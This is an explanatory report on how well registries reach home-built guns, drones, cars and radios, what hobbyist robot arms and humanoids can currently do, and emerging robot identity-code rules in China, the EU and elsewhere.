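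New Zealand opened a new gun registry in June 2023. Three years later it included 138,115 of the country's 219,955 licence holders, or 63%, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it held 703,894 guns, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2026). The other 37% of licence holders may still be complying with the law, because the final deadline is in mid-2028 and until then many owners need to register only after an event such as buying a gun or moving house.

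New Zealand's Firearms Safety Authority says about a third of the new entries have needed some correction by hand, but its staff also compare the records with the guns in owners' safes when the owners renew their licences. According to the New Zealand Deerstalkers' Association, a hunters' group, police told an official review in 1996 that universal registration had little benefit without checks every two or three years.

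Compliance with registration has been lowest for military-style guns, whose owners had the most reason to fear a ban. After a gunman killed 13 people at Aramoana in 1990, New Zealand gave owners of military-style semi-automatics until May 1993 to get a stricter licence, convert the guns or get rid of them. They registered about 6,500 of an estimated 15,000 or more, according to the sociologist Newbold in *The 1997 Review of Firearms Control*. That is at most 43%, although some owners will have lawfully converted or sold their guns instead. In Canada, police estimated that owners registered about 12% of the military-style semi-automatics imported before a 1991 restriction. Connecticut and New York ordered owners to register assault weapons in 2013, and registrations in both states fell far short of most estimates of the number owned.

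The Canadian figure of 12% comes from criminologist Gary Mauser. The pro-gun magazine TheGunMag quotes him as saying that roughly a sixth of guns end up in a new registry. That share may be about right for guns whose owners expect to lose them, but it is far too low for ordinary long guns in Canada and Quebec.

A registry can therefore do badly even when nobody builds at home, and many people can register without a shop doing it for them. Still, California was much less successful at registering home-made guns than Canada was at registering long guns. One likely reason is that Canada and New Zealand licensed gun owners before asking them to register their guns, so officials knew whom to write to, while California had no list of people who had bought kits.

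### Five kinds of home-built hardware

In this table, the gun columns describe California's rules, the car column describes Britain's, and the drone and radio columns describe US federal rules.

| | Guns from kits | Printed guns | Drones | Cars | Amateur radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration point | Before building | None, since printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence is illegal | First outdoor flight | First use on public roads | First transmission |
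| What the record covers | Gun and builder | Nothing | Owner | Car and owner | Operator |
| Who is exempt | Licensed manufacturers, under separate rules | No private builder | Hobbyists whose drones weigh 250 grams or less | Owners who never use public roads | Users of CB and low-power devices |
| How others notice non-compliance | Police find the gun | Police find the gun or the printer | Someone sees the drone, or a receiver picks up no broadcast | Plates, cameras, insurers, buyers | Other amateurs miss a call sign, or agents trace the signal |
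| What the owner gains | Protection from prosecution | Nothing, as registration is impossible | Legal flying | Road use, insurance, resale value | More power, more frequencies, people to talk to |
| Best evidence of coverage | At most 17% | No registry | No figure for home-built drones | No figure for home-built cars, but perhaps one vehicle in 4,000 on the road has never had a tax licence | No figure for unlicensed operators |

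Only the kit gun column has a percentage for home builders. The belief that the car and radio systems reach home builders better is based on how hard it is to use the equipment for long without a registration or licence and, for cars, also on a survey of all vehicles.

### Testing five explanations

Five cases are too few to isolate one cause, especially when possible causes occur together. A car, for example, is both easy to see and worth registering. The cases also differ in law and culture. Americans have a constitutional right to keep guns but not cars, and radio amateurs belong to clubs that take pride in the rules. Amateur radio and CB are easier to compare than most, because the same agency regulated similar equipment in the same country, but the two hobbies attracted different people.

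Public visibility explains car registration well, but riders also use overpowered electric bicycles in full view and seldom register them. Canadian long guns don't fit this explanation either, because owners may have registered about four in five even though the guns are kept in cupboards most of the time.

Amateur radio did better than CB because registering benefited the operator, whereas CB users lost nothing by skipping the licence. Canada's compensation scheme for banned guns fits this explanation less well. Officials set aside almost C$250 million, yet owners declared just over 67,000 guns, about half the number expected, according to CKPG Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026).

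The estimate may have been too high, and owners can wait. The Yukon government (2026) says an amnesty will protect them until 90 days after a Supreme Court ruling, which it does not expect before mid-2027. Canada was also paying people to give up their guns, while car owners register so they can keep using their cars. The benefit that seems to matter is permission to do what the owner already wanted to do.

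Some registries may reach home builders because the builders depend on a part that few people can make, but this doesn't explain every case. One company supplied most of the unfinished frames for gun kits, and police found fewer ghost guns after new rules and lawsuits targeted the kit trade. Amateur radio hobbyists, however, get licences even though they can buy ordinary electronic parts from almost anyone. Applications for serial numbers in California also fell in 2022, so the pressure on kit companies probably reduced the number of people building guns without making the remaining builders more willing to register.

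Citizens Band radio had too many users for the FCC to police, with four travelling teams for more than a million licences. Britain has tens of millions of cars, but nearly all of those in traffic are taxed. Cameras do most of the checking, so the work doesn't grow much with the number of cars. Having few items to register doesn't guarantee complete records. In New Zealand, police vetted every applicant for the special licence for military-style rifles, but fewer than half of the estimated 15,000 rifles entered the records.

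The last explanation, that registries reach careless users but not people who intend harm, fits home-made guns but not cars. Some buyers chose gun kits to avoid leaving a record. Criminals often use cars, yet nearly every car is registered, and a criminal who wants to hide copies another car's plate. Intent to do harm therefore affects how people evade a registry as well as whether they enter it.

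The best explanation is that builders register when they both need the registration to use what they built and expect people other than the police to notice if they don't have it. This accounts for the success of registries for cars, aircraft and amateur radio, and for the poor results with home-made guns and electric bicycles. It doesn't account for Canada's long guns, where the earlier licensing of owners is a better explanation. Drones are hard to place because hobbyists fly them in the open but gain little from registering.

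### Do criminals register?

Gun owners told the RCMP's evaluators that a long-gun registry made no sense because "criminals don't register their firearms". Newbold's account of six notorious shooting incidents in New Zealand between 1994 and 1997 supports their argument. Five of the six men had no valid licence. Two stole guns from shops just before the shootings, and two took a gun from a relative. Newbold doubts that the stricter laws proposed in 1997, which included recording every gun on its owner's licence, would have prevented any of the six incidents.

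But some misused guns are registered. When the RCMP checked long guns that Canadian police had seized since November 2008, it found 46.5% of them in the registry. Loan describes these as guns from crime scenes, but police also seize guns after family disputes or when a licence lapses. Loan also cites a newspaper's figure of 54.3% for guns seized in Quebec after a crime or suicide over the 20 years to 2011. Someone may register a hunting rifle with no thought of harming anyone and still threaten a spouse with it ten years later.

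Unregistered guns may still be more dangerous on average. They made up 53.5% of the long guns seized in Canada. If the country had 8 million long guns in 2009, 16% of them were unregistered, and the formula in the first section implies that police were about six times as likely to seize an unregistered long gun as a registered one. If there were 14 million, police seized both at about the same rate. The sixfold figure is probably too high, because police sometimes seize a gun because it is unregistered.

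Canadian police mostly used the registry to find out about people before anything happened. In 2009 they made an average of 9,806 searches a day, about 95% of them by name or address and under 3% by serial number. Many were automatic, because several forces had set their computers to search the gun records whenever an officer looked somebody up. Home-built guns are a particular problem here because an officer who finds nothing listed at an address may wrongly assume there is no gun in the house.

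Supporters of registries have two main replies to the argument that criminals do not register. One is that registration makes unregistered possession an offence, so police can act before the owner has hurt anyone. The best evidence is California's arrests for owning an unnumbered gun, which more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Relatedly, when the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Firearms Act in 2000, it reasoned that without registration the state could not check whether the person receiving a gun had a licence.

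That power achieves little if nobody follows up. Between July and October 2005, Canada cancelled 2,653 gun registrations because the owners' licences had expired. The agency in charge didn't know what had happened to 62% of the guns, since police had no duty to tell it when they seized or destroyed one. Police also have to come across a home-made gun in the first place.

The other reply is that registries shrink the supply of guns to criminals, because a registered owner can be held responsible for selling to the wrong person. Loan's best evidence is a 2001 study by Daniel Webster and colleagues, who looked at about 108,000 crime guns from 27 American cities. They compared how many had first been sold by a dealer in the same state:

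| Rules where the city was | Crime guns first sold by an in-state dealer |
|---|---|
| Both licensing and registration | 33.7% |
| One of the two | 72.7% |
| Neither | 84.2% |

The pattern suggests that local rules make local guns harder for criminals to get, but only when licensing and registration are combined. But Webster's team measured where the guns came from, and a low local share can mean that criminals bought theirs in the next state. States with both rules may also have other strict gun laws.

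New Zealand's black market offers some support. Newbold found that military-style semi-automatics were the hardest guns to buy illegally and the most expensive, and that thieves rarely got hold of registered ones. Strict storage rules may explain that just as well as the registry does. He also found that many of the illegal handguns had never been registered, because smugglers had brought them in on foreign ships.

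Loan points out that Canadian break-ins to steal guns rose from 743 in 2013 to 1,116 in 2016, after the long-gun registry ended. That is weak evidence, because gun violence in general also rose over the same period. In 2004, Statistics Canada told Parliament that it could not separate the registry's effect from other factors.

The argument that registries limit criminals' supply of guns is strongest when criminals depend on guns that were first owned lawfully, since a registry makes lawful owners more careful about whom they sell to. A person who prints a frame at home doesn't need to get a gun from a lawful owner, though rules on barrel sales like California's may still make the gun harder to build.

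## Can a capable robot be built at home today?

A hobbyist with a 3D printer and a few hundred dollars can build a robot arm that learns simple tasks. A skilled builder with several thousand dollars can make a child-sized humanoid that walks. Nobody appears to have built a robot at home that does varied physical work reliably in an ordinary house. Most open humanoid designs have no hands, and control policies still fail often on tasks they were not trained on.

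### Robot arms

The usual starting point is the SO-101, a small arm that works with Hugging Face's LeRobot library. Hugging Face's build guide, *SO-101*, links to a parts list and instructions for printing the frame. The arm uses six small Feetech motors. *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm* puts everything except the printed parts at about $130. The retailer Seeed Studio offered a motor kit and ready-printed parts for $255.

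According to Robotics Center's *SO-101 Robot Arm*, the arm can reach about 50 centimetres and carry about 500 grams, roughly the weight of a can of soup. Builders normally make two arms, a "leader" that a person moves by hand and a "follower" that copies it. Robotics Center also lists the motors at about $14 each on Alibaba, so the twelve needed for both arms cost around $170.

AhaRobot is a bigger project, with arms on a lifting frame and a mobile base. Its *Get Your Parts* lists the body at $990, the computing equipment at $1,124 and the remote-control gear at $33.

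### Small humanoids

Several university groups and companies have published humanoid designs that other people can copy. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) described their own robot in *Arcadian* and collected figures for earlier ones. The table adds three company designs. The costs are rough and leave out the builder's labour.

| Design | Height | Weight | Powered joints | Reported cost |
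|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToddlerBot | 0.56 m | 3.4 kg | 30 | $6,000 |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 0.80 m | 16 kg | 22 | $4,300 |
| AGILOped | 1.10 m | 14.5 kg | 10 | $6,400 |
| Arcadian | 1.11 m to the shoulder | 20 kg | 19 | $6,800 |
| Asimov 1 | 1.2 m | 35 kg | 25 | $20,000 as a kit |
| Roboto Origin | 1.25 m | 34 kg | 23 | $4,900, unverified |
| RP1 | 1.35 m | n/a | 24 | n/a |

Berkeley Humanoid Lite is the cheapest of the university designs because its makers 3D-print many of the parts that other teams buy. Its printed actuators, the units that drive the joints, make up most of the frame, according to Papp (2026) in *Low(er)-Cost Humanoid Robot Leverages DIY Actuators*. R&D World reports that every non-standard part fits inside a 20-centimetre cube, so a hobby printer can make it. It also reports that Reddit users compared the robot to toys from a decade ago.

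Printed plastic is weak for a larger robot's legs. Shen and colleagues pause the printer halfway through a part, insert an aluminium plate and print over it. In a computer simulation, this made the shin about eight times stiffer. A builder needs access to a water-jet cutter to make the plates, but doesn't need any machined parts.

The finished Arcadian walked across a laboratory, turned round and walked back, though Shen and colleagues say the walking "is not yet perfect". It relied on motion-capture cameras around the room to measure its speed and height, so the same software would not work in a living room. In simulation, the robot moved a box from a table to a rack in all 60 trials. The real robot has only pushed boxes, with a person in a virtual-reality headset controlling its arms.

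RP1, from the Shanghai company RoboParty, looks more athletic. When visitors to a robotics conference in autumn 2026 kicked and shoved it, it corrected its balance and got up after falls. Łysoń (2026) points out in *Pierwszy taki robot na świecie* that a trade-fair demonstration doesn't show how a machine holds up over thousands of hours. RoboParty has published drawings, circuit files and parts lists, but in mid-October its guide to running the software on the physical robot was still "Coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *RoboParty Opens RP1 Humanoid Designs and Software for Researchers* (2026).

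Menlo's *Asimov 1* is closest to a gun kit in form. The company sells a box of parts that it estimates takes 20 hours to assemble, and it also publishes the design for people who want to find their own parts. The kit costs $20,000, up from the $15,000 target price that Hackaday's *Asimov Is An Open Source Humanoid Robot For The Rest Of Us* (2026) reported in May. According to Humanoid.Guide, the robot has no hands or grippers and only a basic walking policy.

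Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes the cheapest option, a two-legged platform with about $2,500 in parts and no upper body yet. Its makers say that anyone who wants the most advanced humanoid should look elsewhere.

There is no count of how many people have built any of these robots. RoboParty says more than 2,600 users have bookmarked its earlier design, Roboto Origin, by starring it on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that doesn't show how many of them built it.

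### Building or buying

Saving money is not a good reason to build a humanoid. Humanoid.Guide gives the launch price of the Unitree R1, a Chinese robot with 26 joints, as about $5,900 in July 2025, less than the parts for Arcadian. Noetix, another Chinese company, priced its small Bumi at about $1,400. It kept the cost down by aiming at education and hobbies rather than heavy work, according to dev.ua. The American company 1X asks $20,000 for its NEO, which runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help with chores, Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*.

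Drones went through a similar change. In 2013, parts for a camera drone could cost a hobbyist up to $1,200, and assembly could take dozens of hours. That year DJI brought out a ready-made drone for $679. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki think Unitree is following the same path (*China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, 2026). If they are right, most small humanoids will come from factories, and the people who still build their own will be those who want to modify the robot, enjoy the work or don't want a seller to know they have one.

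American import policy, by contrast, favors building at home. In July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List. As with drones, the limits apply only to new models, according to the FCC (2026). The robot listing covers finished machines, whereas the drone listing also covered critical components. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) adds that the robot listing applies only to networked machines above 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and excludes fixed industrial arms. An American can therefore still order Chinese motors for a home-built humanoid, even if the newest Chinese humanoid is not on sale. It is unknown whether this has led anyone to start building.

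### How a control policy works

A body without software can't do much. Builders generally use one kind of policy for walking and another for handling objects.

Builders train a robot to walk in a simulator, using reinforcement learning: the program tries movements and gets a higher score for staying upright and following commands. The trained program, called a policy, then runs on the real robot. Arcadian's policy sends new target positions to 11 motors 50 times a second.

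For handling objects, the leading policies are vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and words and put out movements. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the coaster":

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors report the angle of each joint.
2. The neural network processes the images, the joint angles and the instruction together.
3. It predicts a short run of movements. A1, an open model from 2026, predicts eight steps at a time.
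4. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

A downloaded model seldom works well on a new robot straight away, because the cameras, joints and table differ from those in its training data. The builder therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. With the SO-101, the builder guides the leader arm through the task, often dozens of times, while the computer records what the cameras saw and how the arm moved. In its simplest form, the training adjusts the model to minimise

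L = (1/N) · Σ ‖π(oᵢ, ℓ) − aᵢ‖²

In this formula, oᵢ is the set of images and joint angles at recorded moment i, ℓ is the instruction, aᵢ is the movement the person made, and π(oᵢ, ℓ) is the movement the policy predicts. The loss L is the average squared difference between the actual and predicted movements over N moments. Some models, including π0, use a more elaborate objective.

The recordings used for copying mostly show the task going right, which is a weakness. If the gripper drifts by a centimetre, the camera image may be unlike any in the policy's training data, making the next movement worse. The SO-101 pair helps because the leader arm can also follow the follower arm, so a person can take over and correct the robot during learning, according to CNX Software's *SO-ARM101 open-source dual robotic arm kit works with Hugging Face’s LeRobot* (2025).

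### How well the open policies work

OpenVLA, released in 2024, was an early vision-language-action model with open weights. The best-known newer ones are π0 and π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA is working with Hugging Face to add GR00T 1.7 to LeRobot, a software library that also supports a $130 arm.

Without fine-tuning, OpenVLA did badly in a 2026 test on a UR5e, a widely used commercial arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the arm moved steadily but made much the same motion whatever was in front of it, even when the researchers recreated the training scene as closely as they could.

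Newer models do much better after fine-tuning. All the results below come from real robots.

| Test | New policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VLAct, short familiar tasks | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| VLAct, long tasks with unfamiliar objects | 82.5% | 47.5% |
| VLAct, two-armed tasks | 72.0% | 44.0% |
| LM-X, three tasks on one robot | 85.0% | 33.3% |
| LM-X, two tasks on a robot absent from its earlier training | 80.0% | 72.5% |
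| A1, average over several tasks | 56.7% | 47.5% (π0.5), 40.8% (π0) |

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents VLAct and compares it with a model without that robot pre-training. *LM-X* (2026) fine-tuned every policy on the same demonstrations, and its baseline appears to be GR00T N1.7. The A1 figures are from *A1* (2026).

Each group tested its own model, usually with 10 or 20 attempts per task. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. VLAct's 82.5% on long tasks includes credit for each completed step, so the robot may have finished the whole job less often.

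The scores also depend heavily on the test. In the A1 paper, π0 succeeded 41% of the time on the first set of tasks but only 28% on the second. The title of a November 2026 paper, *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, is a fair summary of the problem.

Robot policies handle unfamiliar objects better than unfamiliar tasks. A policy that has learned to clear a table may cope with a toy chicken in place of a cup, but opening a microwave requires a movement it hasn't learned. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 had an average success rate of about 59% on tasks it had trained on and 24% on new ones. Results also varied among the trained tasks: π0.5 closed a jar 87% of the time but never fitted an object onto a square peg. These tests appear to have run in a simulator, so the numbers may not carry over to real robots.

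Home builders would probably get lower figures than these, because the researchers had better robots than an SO-101 and controlled the scene. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. If a robot gets each step of a five-step chore right 90% of the time, it completes the whole chore about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### What still limits a home builder

Actuators are the largest expense and the main limit on strength. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that they make up 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Holding twice the load makes a motor produce about four times the heat, because its turning force is roughly proportional to its current and heat rises with the square of the current. The first version of Unitree's G1 could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before it had to cool down. After two years of improvements, the G1 can hold 5 kilograms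 for about a minute, or carry that weight with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes.

Few home builders can redesign a motor as Unitree did. Arcadian's arm motors each produce at most 7 newton-metres, enough to hold about 1.8 kilograms at 40 centimetres from the joint, ignoring the arm's own weight.

Hands are even harder to build. Arcadian and Asimov 1 have none, and LeRobot Humanoid has no arms. *Humanoid Robot Price Break* reported in early 2025 that a G1 cost $16,000 with three-fingered hands and $21,000 with five-fingered hands. The parts for an entire Berkeley Humanoid Lite cost less than that $5,000 difference.

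Batteries are easy to buy but limit how long the robot can work. Arcadian runs on two DJI drone batteries. Menlo's Asimov 1 has a 491-watt-hour battery, which would last about two hours if the robot drew 250 watts on average. A heavily loaded robot may overheat before its battery runs down.

Builders are responsible for most of the safety engineering. Hugging Face says it is essential to calibrate its humanoid, run safety checks, test it with the motors set to respond gently, and have a reliable power cutoff before running a learned policy on it. Arcadian has a wireless switch that cuts power to the motors. A government examiner inspects a British kit car's brakes before it goes on the road, whereas these robot projects rely on the builder to read the instructions and do the tests.

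### Which parts come from few suppliers?

Most parts of a home-built robot are ordinary goods. Frames come from a desktop 3D printer or a metal-cutting service. Many shops sell screws, bearings, cameras and wiring, and according to AhaRobot's list, builders can buy all its materials on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. *MEVITA* (2025) describes a two-legged robot made from parts ordered online and welded sheet metal. For the small computer, Arcadian uses one from NVIDIA, Asimov 1 uses a Raspberry Pi and a Radxa board, and Roboto Origin uses one from D-Robotics.

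Actuators are the closest thing to a bottleneck. The Chinese company Damiao supplies the motors for both Arcadian and Roboto Origin, according to Shen and colleagues and Humanoid.Guide's *Welcome, Roboto Origin!*. But builders can switch to another brand, and the Berkeley design shows that some builders can print much of the actuator themselves.

Strain-wave gears, which many industrial arms use for precision, do come from few makers. They take about 13 manufacturing steps, including hours of heat treatment. HarmonicDrive needed decades to perfect the process, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that its Chinese rival Leaderdrive still lags on reliability after more than 20 years. Cheap humanoids instead use a strong motor with a simple planetary gearbox, in which small gears circle a central one. Many factories can make these gearboxes on standard machines.

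Builders therefore depend more on China than on any single company. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe about 200 humanoid robot companies in China and more than 3,000 suppliers of drone components, many of whose motors and batteries also work in robots. Parts can cost 20% to 40% less there than in the West, and most American robotics start-ups already buy from China.

Polymer80's collapse removed the largest source of unfinished gun frames. eWeek's *$15K Humanoid Robot Kit Aims to Bring Bipedal Robotics to the Masses* reports that K-Scale Labs, an American company that sold an open humanoid called K-Bot for $8,999, shut down after it failed to raise money. Yet Shen and colleagues still cited its published designs in November 2026. Closing a robot kit company makes building less convenient, but people who have the files can still order the parts elsewhere.

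### Could a home-built robot do serious harm?

Whether a robot can be built at home has little bearing on how dangerous it is. An SO-101 can pinch a finger or knock over a candle, but it can't lift a bag of sugar. Larger robots can injure people just by falling. The energy of a fall is roughly the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. If that centre is halfway up the body, a falling ToddlerBot releases about 9 joules and a falling Asimov 1 about 206. The Asimov 1 could badly hurt a small child standing next to it.

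Someone who wants to hurt people already has easier means than today's open humanoids, which can carry little, mostly lack hands and walk well only in favourable conditions. Their poor autonomy is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a person can steer them remotely. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most G1s doing paid work, mainly moving light boxes, were under remote control. But remote control requires an operator, who can usually attend to only one robot at a time.

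Even a weak robot can be used to spy. K&L Gates reports that a security flaw discovered in early 2026 exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from thousands of factory-made household robots. Another flaw let an attacker take over Unitree robots and search for others nearby. A home-built robot with a camera and Wi-Fi could have similar weaknesses, and its owner might have no manufacturer to fix them.

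The physical risk would grow if cheap designs gained strong hands and control software that could handle unfamiliar tasks. Shen and colleagues plan to add wrists and hands to Arcadian, then record demonstrations by remote control so that the robot can learn to do the work itself.

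## Which existing and proposed rules would register robots, and do they cover home-built ones?

China has started giving each humanoid robot an official identity code, and no other country appears to have anything similar. The code identifies the manufacturer, so it is of little use for home-built robots. The European Union's law on machines covers home builders but has no registry. Japan, South Korea and some American states regulate robots on pavements.

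### How the idea began

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Zak Colangelo suggested that robots carry lights and markings that show what they can do, along with serial numbers and radio-readable chips that identify their owners. They thought the law should often allow people to disable a robot or drone that seems to be spying on them, because a drone that escapes with a recording can do harm that is hard to remedy later. But someone who can't tell what a machine is doing may smash a harmless one. The proposal was partly meant to help bystanders judge a robot on the spot, whereas police trace a gun after a crime.

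Frank Pasquale, another American law professor, argued in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that a robot should always indicate who created it, who controls it and who owns it. A home-built robot could have several creators, such as a university that published the frame design, a company that published the control policy and a hobbyist who put them together.

The European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for an EU-wide register of advanced robots "where relevant and necessary for specific categories". The Commission would set the criteria, and a new EU agency might run the register. Parliament also suggested considering compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with a registration number that would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund.

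Parliament did not settle whether home-built robots would have to be registered, and the Commission never proposed the register. Much of the public argument was about another suggestion in the resolution, that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons".

### China's identity codes

Hubei province acted first, with plans to give humanoid robots 29-character ID codes, according to Chen and Liu's *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (2026). A standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) then launched a national platform on 22 May, as Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026) reports. The code uses two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle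 Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*).

The registration point is the factory gate. TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026) reports that each robot gets its code on leaving the factory. The accompanying standard adds duties for later in the robot's life, which 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, set out for the state news agency Xinhua:

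- Every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in the product information system.
- A service company that replaces key parts needs authorisation, and must link the code to the robot again and retest it.
- Before recycling, someone must wipe the robot's data and cancel its links.

By early June the platform had given codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, including all of Unitree's. Slashdot's *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots* (2026) quotes a BBC report that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids this year. The 28,000 may include robots from earlier years, so these figures can't be used to calculate what share of robots the platform covers.

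Anyone who scans the code with a phone can see the manufacturer, model and production date, none of which identifies the owner, according to Guangming Daily (2026). Chinese officials mainly want to settle who is responsible after an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, told Xinhua that without a reliable, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell whether the user or a defect caused an accident. The code can lead an investigator to the company responsible for a defect. If someone abandons a humanoid after using it in a burglary, police would still have to ask the manufacturer or the shop who bought it. American police do much the same with a pistol's serial number, except that US law requires the shop to keep a record of the buyer.

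Taken literally, the rule that every humanoid used in China needs an entry covers home-built ones. But the third to sixth characters of a robot's number are a company code, which a private builder doesn't have. The system's members are manufacturers, and there is no known procedure for an individual to join. If each of the four characters can be a letter or a digit, there are 36⁴ possible codes, or about 1.7 million, which is enough for every home builder to have one.

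### The draft rules for all robots

On 5 November 2026 China's industry ministry, MIIT, published draft rules that would extend identity codes from humanoids to every kind of robot, including industrial arms. 每日经济新闻's *工信部公开征求《机器人产品标识码管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》意见* (2026) reports that the ministry wants a single "identity card" for robots to support safety governance across the industry. Comments are due by 5 December.

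The Chinese financial site 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the procedure:

1. The manufacturer requests codes from an online platform. It may not normally request more in a year than three times its previous year's output.
2. Before each robot leaves the factory, the manufacturer marks it in at least three ways: in digital storage, in a form people can read and in a form machines can read. The marks must be durable and impossible to alter or erase.
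3. Within 20 working days of marking the robot, the manufacturer reports the code as used.
4. On 31 January each year, the platform cancels any codes from the previous year that nobody has reported as used.

The limit on requests presumably stops companies from stockpiling spare codes or selling them to counterfeiters. Britain's number plate trade has thousands of unvetted suppliers and no such safeguard.

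The draft refers to a national standard on robot codes, GB/T 48541-2026. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) points out that the standard is voluntary and still a draft, but becomes binding in practice once a government rule requires it.

All these duties fall on the manufacturer, which must also report the serial numbers of robots sold before the rules begin, so owners have nothing to do. California's serial-number scheme for gun builders failed because it depended on owners coming forward. Putting the duties on manufacturers avoids that problem, but it also means the rules would probably miss home-built robots completely. A company with no previous output can justify its request with a document such as a capacity report, which a hobbyist who has built one robot is unlikely to have.

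It is less clear whether kits are covered. If a Chinese company sells all the parts of a humanoid in a box, officials could treat it as the manufacturer and expect a code before the box ships. They could also decide that no code is required because no robot has left the factory. In the United States, it took decades and a Supreme Court case to settle a similar question about guns.

MIIT also wants to make a code compulsory for humanoids through a mandatory national standard on humanoid ethics. It announced the plan on 2 December, with comments open from 3 to 9 December, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). Most of the plan concerns privacy and emotional dependence, but it would also require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof code. The comments are on whether to write the standard, so its text is some way off.

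Home builders abroad may notice a Chinese export restriction sooner. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for certain legged and wheel-legged robots and for some components, software and technology, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). If the list includes the kind of motors hobbyists order, some hobbyists may have to find other suppliers.

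### The European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a machine and either sells it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use. A machine is broadly a set of linked parts, at least one of them moving, with a drive system and a specific application. A home-built robot arm that sorts screws fits that description fairly easily. The specific application of a general-purpose humanoid is harder to identify.

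A person who builds such an arm for a home workshop therefore has the same basic duties as a factory. The builder must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements, keep technical documents for ten years, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. The machine must carry its maker's name and a type designation or serial number. But none of this goes into an official record, and an authority sees the documents only if it asks the builder for them.

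The regulation is less strict for people who alter a machine than for people who build one. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on a manufacturer's duties, except a non-professional who modifies their own machine for their own use. A hobbyist in Lyon who replaces both arms of their own Unitree humanoid is therefore exempt, while a neighbour who builds a much weaker robot from loose parts is a manufacturer.

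The regulation also treats a machine as complete if only the software for its intended application is missing, so a company cannot escape the rules by selling a robot body and leaving the customer to download the control policy. If a machine-learning system that can change its own behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a child comes near, an outside body must assess that system. In principle, this applies to home builders too. It is unknown how often authorities check machines in private homes, but such checks are presumably very rare.

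The EU AI Act of 2024 mostly does not regulate home builders. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from users' duties. It also exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the act's bans or must disclose to people that they are dealing with AI. Developers of open models have lighter documentation duties, except for the most powerful models.

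The EU AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems, and the provider must register a system there before it goes on the market or into service. The database covers a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing, so a robot is not included just because it is a robot. Each entry covers a type of system, so a thousand identical robots would share one entry, and the database would not link the number on any one of them to its owner.

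### Robots on pavements

Japan has the closest thing to a registration rule that could cover a home-built robot. Since April 2023, anyone who wants to use a small remotely operated vehicle with a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour on public roads, usually for deliveries, must first notify the prefecture's public safety commission and display the notification number on the vehicle. As with drones and cars, the duty applies to use in public, so it does not depend on who built the machine.

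South Korea changed its laws in the same year to let robots of up to 500 kilograms use pavements at up to 15 kilometres an hour. The robots first need a safety certificate, and their operators need insurance. South Korea appears to have no registry for robots that stay indoors.

More than twenty American states have laws on delivery robots, and some of them require identification. Florida's law requires a plate or marker with a unique number and the operator's name and contact details. This lets people contact the operator, but the operator doesn't have to send the information to a state registry. The law defines the operator as an "entity or its agent", which suggests that legislators had delivery companies in mind, not hobbyists.

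San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, has gone further for humanoids. In August 2026 its supervisors unanimously approved a resolution that calls for permits and an emergency kill switch, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reports that they voted 4–0 in September to set up a permit system for businesses that use autonomous robots, and that the county also wants employers who replace workers with robots to offer equally paid jobs, severance or retraining fees. Both votes were about commercial use, so a business would need a permit for a home-built humanoid, but someone using the same robot for their own housework would not.

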